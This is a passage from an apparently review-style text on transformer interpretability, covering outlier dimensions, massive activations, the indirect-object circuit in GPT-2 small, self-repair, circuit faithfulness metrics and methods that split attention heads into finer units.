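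A coordinate that is large but constant would raise all similarities without much affecting which pairs look most alike. So the researchers also removed the top dimension and checked how well the new similarities matched the original ones. In layer 11 of BERT, the new similarities explained only 4.6% of the variance in the originals, and in XLNet's final layer 2.8%. In GPT-2's final layer, they explained 82% after one dimension was removed but 23% after three were. For word2vec, an older method that gives each word a single fixed vector, the figure was 99.8%.

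The remedy is to standardise each dimension by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Without standardisation, similarities in the late layers agreed poorly with human ratings of how similar two words are, and earlier researchers had concluded that late layers lose general information about word meaning. With it, the late layers matched the ratings about as well as the middle layers, or better. The earlier conclusion about whole layers was false, and a few outlier dimensions had caused the error.

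Timkey and van Schijndel also set individual dimensions to zero. In GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dimensions that dominated cosine similarity barely changed the predictions. By contrast, Kovaleva and colleagues raised XLNet's loss from 5.2 to 8.4 by disabling two dimensions. These results may not conflict, because Kovaleva and colleagues disabled the dimensions in every layer, while Timkey and van Schijndel did so in one late layer at a time. The two teams also selected their dimensions differently.

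Researchers now often check for this problem. In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026), the largest dimension held about 9% of the variance on average, ranging from 1% to 17% across models. *Everyone Was Right* (2026), a study of how models represent words, reports one set of results with and without standardisation, and in the smallest model they hardly differ. Outliers don't distort every whole-layer measure, but researchers can't tell which ones are affected without checking.

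### Outlier dimensions and massive activations

More recent work separates two phenomena that the early studies tended to mix. Some dimensions have large values on most inputs, especially in the last layer. Others have extremely large values, called massive activations, on only a few tokens, mainly in the middle layers.

Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, studied outlier dimensions in the last layer of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They counted a dimension as an outlier if its median activation over 50,000 passages fell within the most extreme 1% of all values in the layer. Each model had 4 to 38 outliers. Setting them to zero cut next-word accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3% in Pythia-12b and from 49.9% to 32.2% in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Removing the same number of random dimensions changed accuracy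 by at most 0.1 percentage points.

When Macocco and colleagues kept only Pythia-12b's 36 outlier dimensions and removed the other 5,084, the model predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages. A token's logit is the dot product of the last layer's output with a vector for that token, so they could calculate how much the outlier dimensions added to it. Even where Pythia correctly predicted "States", these dimensions added about 5 to the logit of "the". The model still predicted "States" because the other dimensions more than made up the difference. The outlier dimensions add a nearly constant amount to the logits of common words, and the other dimensions have to outweigh it for the model to predict a rarer word.

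This account holds for five of the eight models. In OPT-13b and Gemma-9b, removing the outliers lowered accuracy by less than half a point. The account also conflicts with the results for BERT, which predicted common words more often after Puccetti and colleagues disabled its outliers. Macocco and colleagues suggest that differences in model type and selection criteria may explain the conflict.

Massive activations are rarer and larger than other outliers. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term for values that can be 100,000 times larger than others. In LLaMA2-7B they appear in dimensions 1415 and 2533, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. Their values hardly depend on the input, so they act like constants. By a common criterion, a massive activation has a magnitude above 100 and more than 1,000 times the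 median magnitude in the same vector. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports activations that meet this criterion in 20 of 24 recent models, the largest being about 700,000 in Gemma 3.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) worked out how these values arise in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. One or two early layers add them to the residual stream, where they persist until a late layer adds roughly the opposite values. In LLaMA2-7B, the source is an MLP whose output in an affected dimension k is approximately λ_k(s · h)², where h is the MLP's normalised input, s is a fixed direction and λ_k is a large constant. The affected dimensions share nearly the same s, so they spike together when a token's h lines up with s. The first token's h lines up because that token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear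 map to it in every text.

In this account, a direction triggers the spike, even though the spike appears in single dimensions. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead identifies a single coordinate of the MLP's input that controls whether the spike occurs. Both accounts could be right if the direction lies mostly along that coordinate.

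Researchers disagree about whether massive activations serve a purpose. These activations help create attention sinks, which are tokens that many heads attend to regardless of the text. But when Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with normalisation in a different place, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 92. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 10.0 instead of 10.1, and most of the attention sinks remained.

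*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) argues against the view that massive activations arise only because one residual stream has to hold both temporary results and the final answer. Vemula split the residual stream into a scratch stream, which layers could overwrite, and a protected stream, which layers could only add to and from which the model read its final answer. In a model with 290 million parameters, a large dimension still appeared in the protected stream, with values 3.4 times higher on the first token than on average. A stronger penalty on writing to the protected stream raised this ratio to 4.7.

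Vemula concludes that the model relies on the feature, but the experiment shows only that outlier values can return after a change of architecture. The protected stream receives its content from the scratch stream, and the outlier was in dimension 22 of both, so it may have been copied across. In the ordinary model used for comparison, the largest dimension was no higher on the first token than elsewhere, so it wasn't a typical massive activation. A model with normalised queries and keys (the vectors that determine attention weights) reached a similar loss with almost no concentration on the first token.

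### The optimiser explanation

Frequent words or the use of a constant in attention could explain why a model has a strong feature, but not why the feature lies along a coordinate axis. The main suspected cause of this alignment is Adam, the most common optimiser for language models. For each weight separately, Adam keeps running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient, then divides the average gradient by the square root of the average squared gradient.

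Adam's updates depend on the choice of axes. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 4). Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a simpler optimiser, takes a step proportional to (3, 4). Adam's first step is proportional to (1, 1), because it divides each entry by its own size. If we rotate the axes so that the first one points along the gradient, the gradient becomes (5, 0) and Adam's first step becomes proportional to (1, 0). In the original coordinates, that step points along (0.6, 0.8) instead of (1, 1). SGD would take the same step either way. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues found in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) that Adam trains transformers less well after a random rotation of the weights.

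Elhage and colleagues arrived at the Adam optimizer as their explanation by elimination. They measured kurtosis, which is 3 for normally distributed values and higher when a few values are extreme. The coordinates of a random direction look like draws from a normal distribution, so a residual stream with no special axes should have a kurtosis of about 3. In their ordinary model, it was far higher. In one of their models with random rotations, the stream's kurtosis was 3, but the vectors still had extreme values in the coordinates that the layers used for computation, which are also the coordinates in which Adam adjusts the weights.

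Direct comparisons support the view that the Adam optimiser causes outlier dimensions. Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, trained the same small model with Adam and with SGD until the losses matched, which took SGD about 16 times as many steps. Kurtosis rose to more than 100 above the value for a normal distribution with Adam and stayed at that value with SGD. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, measured a kurtosis of 140 with Adam and about 3 with SGD. They also built a version of Adam that rotates the gradients before computing its averages, which removed the outliers without making the model worse.

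Adam doesn't explain what the outliers do. According to *S2D* (2026), a paper on compressing models, the main directions in a model's weights carry meaningful information, but their extreme size is mostly a by-product of optimisation. A model trained with SGD might therefore give common words the same boost along a direction spread over all its coordinates, in which case disabling its dimensions one at a time would reveal nothing unusual.

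### Interpreting a large effect

If zeroing a single dimension ruins a model's predictions, the model depends on that dimension's usual value, but this may have little to do with any information the dimension carries. When the value is nearly constant and far from zero, the damage may come only from the abnormal input that zero ablation creates.

Normalisation can add to the damage. The vector in the earlier example has one coordinate of 50 and 767 entries of 1 or −1. Dividing it by its root mean square, √(3267/768) ≈ 2.06, shrinks the small entries to about 0.48. If the large coordinate is first set to zero, the root mean square is about 1 and the small entries keep their full size. Zeroing one coordinate therefore roughly doubles the other 767 after normalisation, so the effect on the output can't be attributed to that dimension alone.

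A researcher who claims that a dimension represents a concept needs evidence that its value follows the concept across varied inputs, and that changing it within its normal range alters behaviour related to the concept and little else. The outlier dimensions in these studies mostly fail the second test, because disabling them harms grammar judgements, sentence comparison and ordinary word prediction. Even in the clearest case, the bonus for common words in Pythia-12b, 36 dimensions produce the effect together.

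## Indirect object identification traced through attention heads

Rotating the residual stream scrambles its coordinates but leaves every attention head's behaviour unchanged, so a head is a safer unit to describe than an embedding dimension. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known attempt to explain a behaviour head by head. It traces how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "After Mary and John went to the park, John gave a book to" with the correct indirect object, "Mary".

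The prompts came from 15 templates filled with random names. The logit difference, which is the logit of the right name ("Mary") minus that of the wrong one ("John"), averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher on 99.3% of prompts. Predicting the right name outright is harder, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the model does so with about 80% accuracy.

### A circuit of 26 heads

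Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using path patching, which replaces one head's output with its value on another prompt but lets the change reach only a chosen later component. Their other prompt contained three unrelated names. The later component can be the final logits or another head's query, which helps determine where that head attends. They first found the heads that directly affected the logits, then the heads that affected those, and so on back to the early layers.

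The search found 26 heads in seven classes. In the usual notation, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, with both numbers counted from zero.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about each token to the next position |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Detect the same repetition with help from the previous token heads |
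| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name movers away from "John", the subject (S) |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Copy "Mary" when the name movers are missing |

Duplicate token heads at the second "John" attend to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. Induction heads, also at the second "John", get the same information from "went", the token after the first "John", where previous token heads have copied information about that name. At the final token, "to", the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and add this information to the name movers' queries. The name movers then attend mainly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

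The S-inhibition heads could be passing on which name is repeated or where it first occurred. To separate these effects, Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' outputs from altered prompts. The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" was approximately 2.31P + 0.99T. P is 1 if the position information is correct and −1 if it points to "Mary" instead. T is 1 for the correct repeated name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for "Mary". When both were reversed, the measured difference was −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". Position had a larger effect than identity, which the model's answers alone would not have shown.

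If this account is right, the model should struggle when "Mary" is also repeated. Inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause raised the share of prompts on which "John" scored higher than "Mary" from 0.7% to 23.4%. Adding an extra mention of "John" instead lowered it to 0.4%.

To measure faithfulness, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average output on prompts with three different names. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the full model's performance. They left the MLPs intact, although other researchers have since found a direction inside one MLP that can change the answer on this task.

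A simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the negative and backup name movers, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference. Closely matching the full model therefore doesn't show that a circuit contains the right heads. Wang and colleagues also tested completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model. If the circuit is complete, the two should still perform alike. They did differ only slightly when random sets of heads were removed from the 26-head circuit and the full model. But a search for the worst case found a set whose removal left them 3.09 apart, nearly the size of the original logit difference. The full model can evidently use components that the circuit leaves out.

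### Opposing heads in one layer

Layer 10 contains both a name mover, 10.0, and a negative name mover, 10.7. Because the heads' outputs add up, a researcher who measures the whole layer sees only their net effect. Suppose head 10.0 added 1 to the logit difference and head 10.7 subtracted 0.9. The layer's direct contribution would then be 0.1, and the researcher might conclude that the layer has almost nothing to do with the task.

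The real heads cancel each other only partly, but the effect is large. When Wang and colleagues removed head 10.7 from the circuit after already removing head 11.10, the logit difference rose from 3.13 to 4.07. Layer 10 also contains four of the eight backup heads, whose contributions are part of the same sum.

Wang and colleagues guessed that the model learns a head that opposes the right answer because this hedges against confident mistakes. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one such head, 10.7, on ordinary web text and found a more general role. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it suppresses "love", which makes "war" more likely. On Wang and colleagues' prompts, the name movers in layer 9 already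 predict "Mary", so the same mechanism suppresses the correct name.

McDougall and colleagues removed everything head 10.7 does except copy suppression, and this preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions. Few components of a language model have been described so completely, and it would be hard to reach this description by studying layer 10 as a whole.

Heads and layers also differ in this way in newer models. In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a task that required finding information in a long text. A few heads in a layer contributed most to the correct answer and many contributed almost nothing, while the outputs of whole layers changed only gradually with depth. They used this finding to convert part of Qwen3-1.7B to a form of attention that needs less computation. Selecting individual heads let them convert seven for every one they left unchanged,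 with about the same long-text performance as a design that converted three layers for every one left unchanged.

### Self-repair after ablation

Analyzing individual heads can also mislead, because other heads may compensate when some are removed. Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once to check for heads they had missed, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Path patching in the ablated model revealed other heads that now wrote "Mary" to the output, and the researchers called the eight strongest "backup name movers". That number is somewhat arbitrary because it depends on a 2% threshold for a head's effect. Four of the eight already behave much like name movers in the intact model, while the others attend to both names equally or mostly to "John".

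Researchers call such compensation self-repair, and it can happen without a spare copy of the missing part. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair on this task to the two negative name movers. Ablating the name movers weakens the model's prediction of "Mary" before these heads act, so they have less to suppress. The backup heads, by contrast, contribute little in the intact model and start to boost "Mary" only after the ablation.

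Single-head ablation therefore understates the importance of the name movers and misses their backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked GPT-2 small's heads by the effect of ablating each one alone. A randomly chosen backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head only 60% of the time (chance is 50%). This rose to 94% when heads were ranked by how much their effect grew after the name movers were removed.

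The S-inhibition heads pose a similar problem. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) patched heads at the last token with their values from other prompts and counted a score of 0.9 as enough to account for the behaviour. No single head scored above 0.073, and none of the 10,296 pairs scored above 0.466, but three of the four S-inhibition heads together passed the threshold. The smallest sufficient group also varied between five models trained with the same recipe but different random seeds. At a stricter threshold of 0.95, some needed two heads and others three.

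Kadem and Zheng (2026) conclude in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that a head's importance depends on which other heads are present. Some of the units that matter here are therefore groups of heads.

Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair comes from dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. But *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that attention layers compensate for one another even in models trained without dropout, so it can't be the whole explanation. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found self-repair for many later-layer heads on general text, which shows that the effect doesn't depend on artificial prompts. The repair was imperfect, though, and ablation usually still had a small effect.

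### How the test changes the faithfulness score

The 87% figure depends on both the circuit and how Wang and colleagues tested it. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) kept the circuit fixed and varied the test procedure.

One choice was whether to ablate nodes or edges. Ablating a node replaces a head's output for every later component that receives it, while ablating an edge replaces it for only one of them. Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of connections between heads but tested it by ablating nodes. When Miller and colleagues ablated the edges outside the circuit, still distinguishing between token positions, the median score was well over 100%. The circuit then favoured "Mary" more strongly than the full model did, which suggests that it lacks connections that normally weaken this preference.

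Scores were also lower when the researchers ablated at every token position, and higher when they computed the average activations from more prompts. Replacing activations with values from a random prompt instead of an average clearly lowered the scores for nodes, but the drop was not clear for edges.

The order of the arithmetic also affects the result. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then calculated a percentage, but one could instead calculate a percentage for each prompt and then average. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. The first method gives 4/4.5, or 89%. The second gives the average of 75% and 200%, or 137.5%. The second method also gave substantially higher scores on the real prompts. Some individual prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, and the middle half of the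 scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. The circuit reproduces the model's average preference much better than the model's behaviour on particular sentences.

These differences raise the question of whether there is one correct circuit. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer that programmers built to calculate the proportion of preceding characters that are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Replacing that connection's activations with values from another input changes nothing, so by this test the connection is outside the circuit. Setting the activations to zero destroys the position information, so by that test the connection is part of the circuit. Both answers are correct because they apply to different definitions of the task, one that takes position as given and one that includes computing it.

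In Wang and colleagues' task, averaging over prompts with three names preserves the information that some name should come next. The 87% therefore measures how well the circuit selects between names and doesn't cover how the model predicts that a name comes next. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) note in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of methods for finding circuits. Their software reports several checks instead of a single score.

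### Singular directions inside a head

All of this work treats a head as indivisible. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) divides each head further using singular value decomposition, a way of writing a matrix as a sum of simple parts.

Before normalisation, the attention score that a head gives token j from position i has the form x_iᵀMx_j, where x_i and x_j are the residual stream vectors and M combines the head's query and key matrices. (The researchers handle constant terms by adding an entry of 1 to each vector.) The decomposition writes M as Σ_k σ_k u_k v_kᵀ. The u_k are perpendicular to one another, as are the v_k, and the singular value σ_k sets the strength of each part. The score becomes

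x_iᵀMx_j = Σ_k σ_k (u_k · x_i)(v_k · x_j).

Each term multiplies one measurement of the current position by one measurement of the earlier token. GPT-2 small has 64 such terms per head. The terms depend only on M, so the objection that a head's 64 internal coordinates are arbitrary doesn't apply to them. Ahmad and colleagues applied the same decomposition to the matrices that determine what a head writes and to the MLPs.

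To find which directions the task needs, the researchers gave each one a mask, a number between 0 and 1 that scales its contribution. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained the masks to use as few directions as possible while keeping the model's output close to the original. In the matrices that write to the residual stream, they replaced the suppressed part with activations from an altered prompt.

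About 9% of the directions across the whole model survived. With only these directions, the model was 70% accurate on the task, compared with 79% for the full model, and its output matched the full model's on 77% of prompts. The surviving directions reproduced the output distribution better than comparable sets chosen by size or at random.

For the name mover 9.6, Ahmad and colleagues describe three directions in the matrix that sets its attention:

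- Direction 1 gives a very high score to the first token of the text, whatever it is. Its mask was 0.53.
- Direction 7 separates names from actions, with average scores of +3.52 and −4.44. Its mask was 0.64.
- Direction 28 responds to people's names, usually more at the first mention than at the second. Its mask was 0.97.

These labels are less certain than the role of the whole head. The word "and" scored between 2.92 and 3.85 on direction 28, more than the second mention of "Kevin" at 2.07, so the direction doesn't respond only to names. Directions 7 and 28 could help to explain why head 9.6 attends to names, but neither label explains how the head favours "Mary" or the first "John" over the other, since both are names on their first mention. The S-inhibition heads solve that problem. Ahmad and colleagues report a direction in head 10.0 that favours the indirect object, but only in 54–59%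 of cases.

The labels also come from reading scores, not from changing one direction at a time to see whether the answer changes as expected. Ahmad and colleagues ran such a test on a different task, where the model completes "So David is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". In several heads, they set the gender-related directions to their average values for the other gender. This changed 83.5% of "he" predictions to "she", but only 4.7% of "she" predictions to "he". At double strength, the figures rose to 100% and 67%. These directions can control the pronoun, but changing most of the "she" predictions required values stronger than the model's usual ones.

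One direction in that experiment had a singular value of 22.07 and pointed towards words such as "her" and "herself", but its mask was close to zero. Its activation was nearly the same for male and female names, so it could not help the model choose between them. A direction's singular value and the words it points towards therefore don't show that the model uses it for a given task.

### The head as a unit

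The head's attention pattern can't be divided among the directions in this matrix, because the head adds up their scores and normalises the total into a single set of attention weights. If one direction raises the score of "Mary", the weight on every other token falls, including tokens that another direction scores highly. The head is the smallest part with its own attention pattern, which makes it a natural unit for tracing how information moves from one token to another. Directions are better for describing what information affects that movement, if experiments confirm their labels.

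Head-level accounts are also hard to compare across models, because head 9.6 in one model has no obvious counterpart in another. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) instead studied this task in six models through small subspaces of the residual stream at the second "John" and at the final token. In GPT-2 small, removing the subspace at the second "John" reduced performance to 0.52, where chance is 0.5. This agrees with the head-level account, in which information about the repetition passes through that token.

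In the other five models, removing either subspace alone left a score of at least 0.72, while removing both lowered it to 0.55 or less. Removing a larger subspace at one position was also enough in some of these models, but not in GPT-2 Large or Llama 3.1. Ablating one unit at a time can therefore understate the importance of subspaces as well as heads.

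## Attention behaviours spread over several heads

When two heads in a layer oppose each other, studying them separately reveals more than studying the layer, but in other cases only the sum of the heads has a clear function. Suppose two heads attend to the same token, and one writes a + b to the residual stream while the other writes a − b, where a and b are unrelated directions. Together they write 2a. If a raises the score of "Potter" and b raises the scores of French words, the layer promotes "Potter". A researcher who studied the heads one at a time would find one that promotes French words and another that suppresses them.

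Ablation is misleading in the same way. The layer writes a + b without the second head and a − b without the first. Either ablation halves the useful signal and leaves an unwanted b term that normally cancels, so both heads seem to help control how much French the model produces.

The cancellation also depends on attention. If the heads attend to the token with weights of 0.9 and 0.5, the layer writes 1.4a + 0.4b. If only one head attends to it, the layer writes a multiple of a + b or of a − b. So two heads can produce three distinct outputs, depending on which of them attend to the token.

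### The hypothesis of attention superposition

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, hypothesise that an attention layer may contain many "attention units", each of which moves one kind of information between certain pairs of tokens. Under attention superposition, a unit can span several heads and a head can contribute to several units, much as concepts in superposition share dimensions. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use the term only when a layer's computations outnumber the heads they are spread over. By their definition, a behaviour can span several heads without superposition.

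There is good evidence that single heads perform several tasks. In Pythia-2.8b, Chughtai and colleagues found one head that helps to recall both sports and countries. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder on each attention layer of GPT-2 small and examined the ten learned features most closely tied to each of the model's 144 heads. They found that all ten were closely related in only 14 heads, and so estimate that about 90% of the heads perform at least two tasks.

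This estimate relies on human judgement and on the autoencoders, but Kissane and colleagues checked one head without them. Head 10.2 appeared both to copy digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and to continue the random characters in picture links. When they ablated each head in layer 10, ablating head 10.2 reduced performance the most on both tasks.

The evidence for functions that span several heads is less direct. Kissane and colleagues trained each autoencoder on the joined outputs of a layer's 12 heads, so every feature direction d has 12 slices, one per head. They measured head k's share of a feature as the length of its slice divided by the sum of all the slices' lengths, ‖d_k‖ / Σ_j ‖d_j‖. According to He and colleagues, this work and an earlier study found features that several heads contribute to.

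This measure can make a feature look more spread out than it is. Suppose the first head's slice has length 0.995 and the other eleven slices have length 0.03 each. The first head's share is then only 75%, although its slice accounts for 99% of the direction's squared length.

Still, researchers can use features that cover a whole layer to answer questions left open by studying heads. In the circuit for indirect objects, some heads pass on the position of the repeated name, but Wang and colleagues did not work out what kind of position this was. Based on three features in layer 5, Kissane and colleagues hypothesised that it was whether the name first came before or after "and". They tested this by patching the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second mention of the name. Values from prompts with different names and extra text, but with the repeated name on the same side of "and",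 preserved 93% of the logit difference, compared with 43% for values from prompts that only replaced "and" with "alongside".

He and colleagues also cite Jermyn and colleagues, who constructed a model in which five known attention units share two heads. Their model proves that superposition is possible in attention, but not that ordinary training produces it.

### Replacing heads with sparse units

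To look for such units in real models, He and colleagues developed Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa. It replaces an attention layer with thousands of much smaller heads. An ordinary head in Pythia-160M copies 64 numbers from each token it attends to, whereas a Lorsa unit copies just one. At position i, the unit computes

z_i = Σ_j A_ij (w_V · x_j),

where x_j is the residual stream at position j, A_ij is the attention weight and w_V is the direction that the unit reads. It then adds z_i times a fixed direction w_O to the layer's output. At each position, only the units with the largest z are active.

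He et al. trained Lorsa to reproduce the output of each attention layer, using text sampled from 800 million tokens per model. They replaced the 12 heads in each layer of Pythia-160M with about 6,000 units, of which 64 are active at a time, and the 32 heads in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B with about 32,000 units, of which 128 are active at a time.

The units aren't fully independent, because groups of them share one attention pattern, with 64 units per group in Pythia and 128 in Llama. Giving every unit its own full-sized queries and keys would have taken too many parameters, and reconstruction became much worse when the queries and keys had fewer dimensions than in the original heads. He and colleagues acknowledge that such a group is almost an ordinary head with a limit on how many of its output directions can be active.

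To evaluate the units, the researchers had GPT-4o describe each one from the texts that activated it most and then predict its activations on other texts. They scored sparse-autoencoder features of the same layers in the same way. Lorsa's units scored better in six of 24 comparisons across Pythia's layers, worse in three and tied in 15, so they are about as easy to describe as the features.

They also searched for known behaviours and found units for induction, copy suppression and counting upwards. Some units in Llama split arithmetic into simple tests. On the prompt "36+62=", three units together fetch the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number to which all three respond.

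The main text reports that about 25% of the units in Pythia-160M span several of the original heads, but the figures in the appendix put the share at about half. For those figures, He and colleagues calculated how much each original head contributes to a unit and counted the fewest heads needed to supply more than 90% of it. About half of the units needed one head, a quarter needed two, an eighth needed three and an eighth needed more. The 25% matches only the units that need exactly two heads, or only those that need three or more. The share also depends on the threshold, since a unit that gets 89% of its output from one head counts as spread over several.

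Another result suggests that the original attention patterns account for most of what a layer does. With freely trained queries and keys, Lorsa left about 11.3% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained. When He and colleagues fixed the queries and keys to those of the original heads, so that no unit could have a new pattern combined from several heads, this rose only to 12.4%.

### Dividing the weights instead of the activations

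Lorsa trains a substitute for the attention layer, and the substitute could reach the same output in a different way. Bushnaq and colleagues avoid a substitute by dividing the model's own weight matrices into parts that add up to the original. They write each matrix as

W = Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ + Δ,

where Δ is a small remainder. Each term U_c V_cᵀ is a parameter subcomponent. It measures how far the input points along the direction V_c and writes that amount along the direction U_c. A matrix may have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the directions can overlap, unlike those in the singular value decomposition of a head.

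Infinitely many sets of subcomponents add up to the same matrix, so training has to select a useful one. A second network gives each subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1 at every token. The researchers then multiply the subcomponent by a number m between g and 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent stays at full strength, and if g is 0, they may weaken it by any amount or remove it. Training penalises any resulting change in the model's output. Further penalties keep total importance low, discourage subcomponents that are important on very many tokens, and keep Δ small.

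Some values of m are random, while an adversarial search picks others to do as much damage as possible. This guards against the kind of cancellation in the opening example, where removing both b and −b has no effect on the output but removing only one does. A test that removed all the supposedly unimportant parts at once would wrongly discard both. This method should mark both as important because it has to tolerate every combination of removals.

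Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with 67 million parameters, four layers and six heads per layer. The model uses about 10,000 subcomponents in total and an average of 205 at each token position.

A subcomponent can span heads because a layer's query matrix produces the queries of all six heads together. U_c therefore has six slices, one for each head, while V_c is common to all of them. The same applies to keys. In head h, the attention score from position i to position j is

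Σ_{c,c′} (V_c · x_i)(U_c^h · R U_c′^h)(V_c′ · x_j),

where c runs over the query subcomponents, c′ runs over the key subcomponents, and R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the two positions. The first and last factors are the same for every head. Only the middle factor varies, and it sets how strongly each head responds to a given pair of subcomponents at a given distance.

### Three behaviours in one layer

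Bushnaq and colleagues traced three behaviours in layer 1, the second of the four layers. They divide among its heads as follows:

| Head | Attention to recent tokens | Attention to syntactic boundaries | Detection of "there is" and "it is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | At least weak | A few tokens back | Almost none |
| 1.1 | Strongest | From a boundary token to itself | Almost none |
| 1.2 | At least weak | Weak and very recent | Almost none |
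| 1.3 | At least weak | Certain boundary tokens, mostly nearby | Strongest |
| 1.4 | Little | Many tokens back | Almost none |
| 1.5 | At least weak | A few tokens back | Weak |

Several heads attend to the previous token. Head 1.1 does so most strongly, placing about 60% of its attention there, so a conventional analysis would call it the previous-token head. But query subcomponent 316 and key subcomponent 329 drive the behaviour in all of these heads. They are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens respectively, and they interact most strongly at short distances, in head 1.1 and in several others.

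When Bushnaq and colleagues ablated query 316, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Ablating any other query subcomponent made no visible difference. Query 316 also takes part in other behaviours, so they ran a more specific test, removing only its interaction with key 329 from the attention scores. This too destroyed the attention to recent tokens across heads.

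The heads don't seem to copy the same information. The directions they read from overlap about as much as random directions would, or slightly less. A layer that attends to the previous token through several heads may therefore be able to copy more information from it than one head could, although the researchers consider this evidence weak.

The second behaviour, which Bushnaq and colleagues call "previous syntax boundary" movement, combines the same query 316 with key 119. This key is important on 16% of tokens, mainly punctuation, brackets and line breaks, but also words such as "the" and "and". The heads attend over different distances, and head 1.4 attends furthest back.

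This behaviour helps the model close brackets. In the online edition of the paper, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) trace how the model continues "< u , v" with ">", to which it gives a probability of 0.547. In layer 1, keys 119 and 329 both help carry information about the open bracket to "v". There, this information seems to help activate a layer 2 query for opening brackets, and the MLPs of layers 2 and 3 then raise the score of ">". When the researchers ablated the subcomponents that write layer 1's attention output at "v", the probability fell to 0.015, though this removed both keys' contributions.

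The third behaviour detects phrases like "there is a problem" and "it is unusual". Query 308 responds to linking verbs such as "is", "seems" and "remain". Key 218 responds to "it", and key 485 responds mostly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". The query also responds to "is" in "she is", but this usually has no effect because neither key is active. The detector is crude, and a verb sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. This behaviour is the least distributed of the three and operates mainly in head 1.3.

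None of the three resembles the opening example, where each head writes something that another has to cancel. Saying that five heads attend to recent tokens would be correct but incomplete. The subcomponents also show that a single pair of directions controls all five, and that a head such as 1.3 takes part in three different behaviours.

### Whether the units belong to the model

All of these units come from training, so they may partly reflect the method. Parameter decomposition in particular is biased towards units that span heads. Suppose two heads read the same direction V but operate independently. The sum of their two terms still has a single read direction, so one subcomponent can replace two, and the penalty on total importance favours the merger. This may well have happened with query 316, which is active almost everywhere. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that a subcomponent with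 weights in several heads is only weak evidence of a shared computation, so they also ran ablations.

Repeating the training is one way to check whether the units are real. Bushnaq and colleagues ran the decomposition with different random seeds and matched each subcomponent with its closest counterpart in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for the write directions and 0.52 for the read directions, compared with about 0.13 before training. For whole subcomponents it was 0.28, mainly because their similarity is the product of the write and read similarities. Transcoders, which are sparse substitutes for MLPs, reached 0.81 when trained in the usual way. The decomposition therefore finds partly different units each time. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally valid decompositions. If so, a particular subcomponent belongs to only one possible description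 of the model, and other researchers couldn't count on finding it again.

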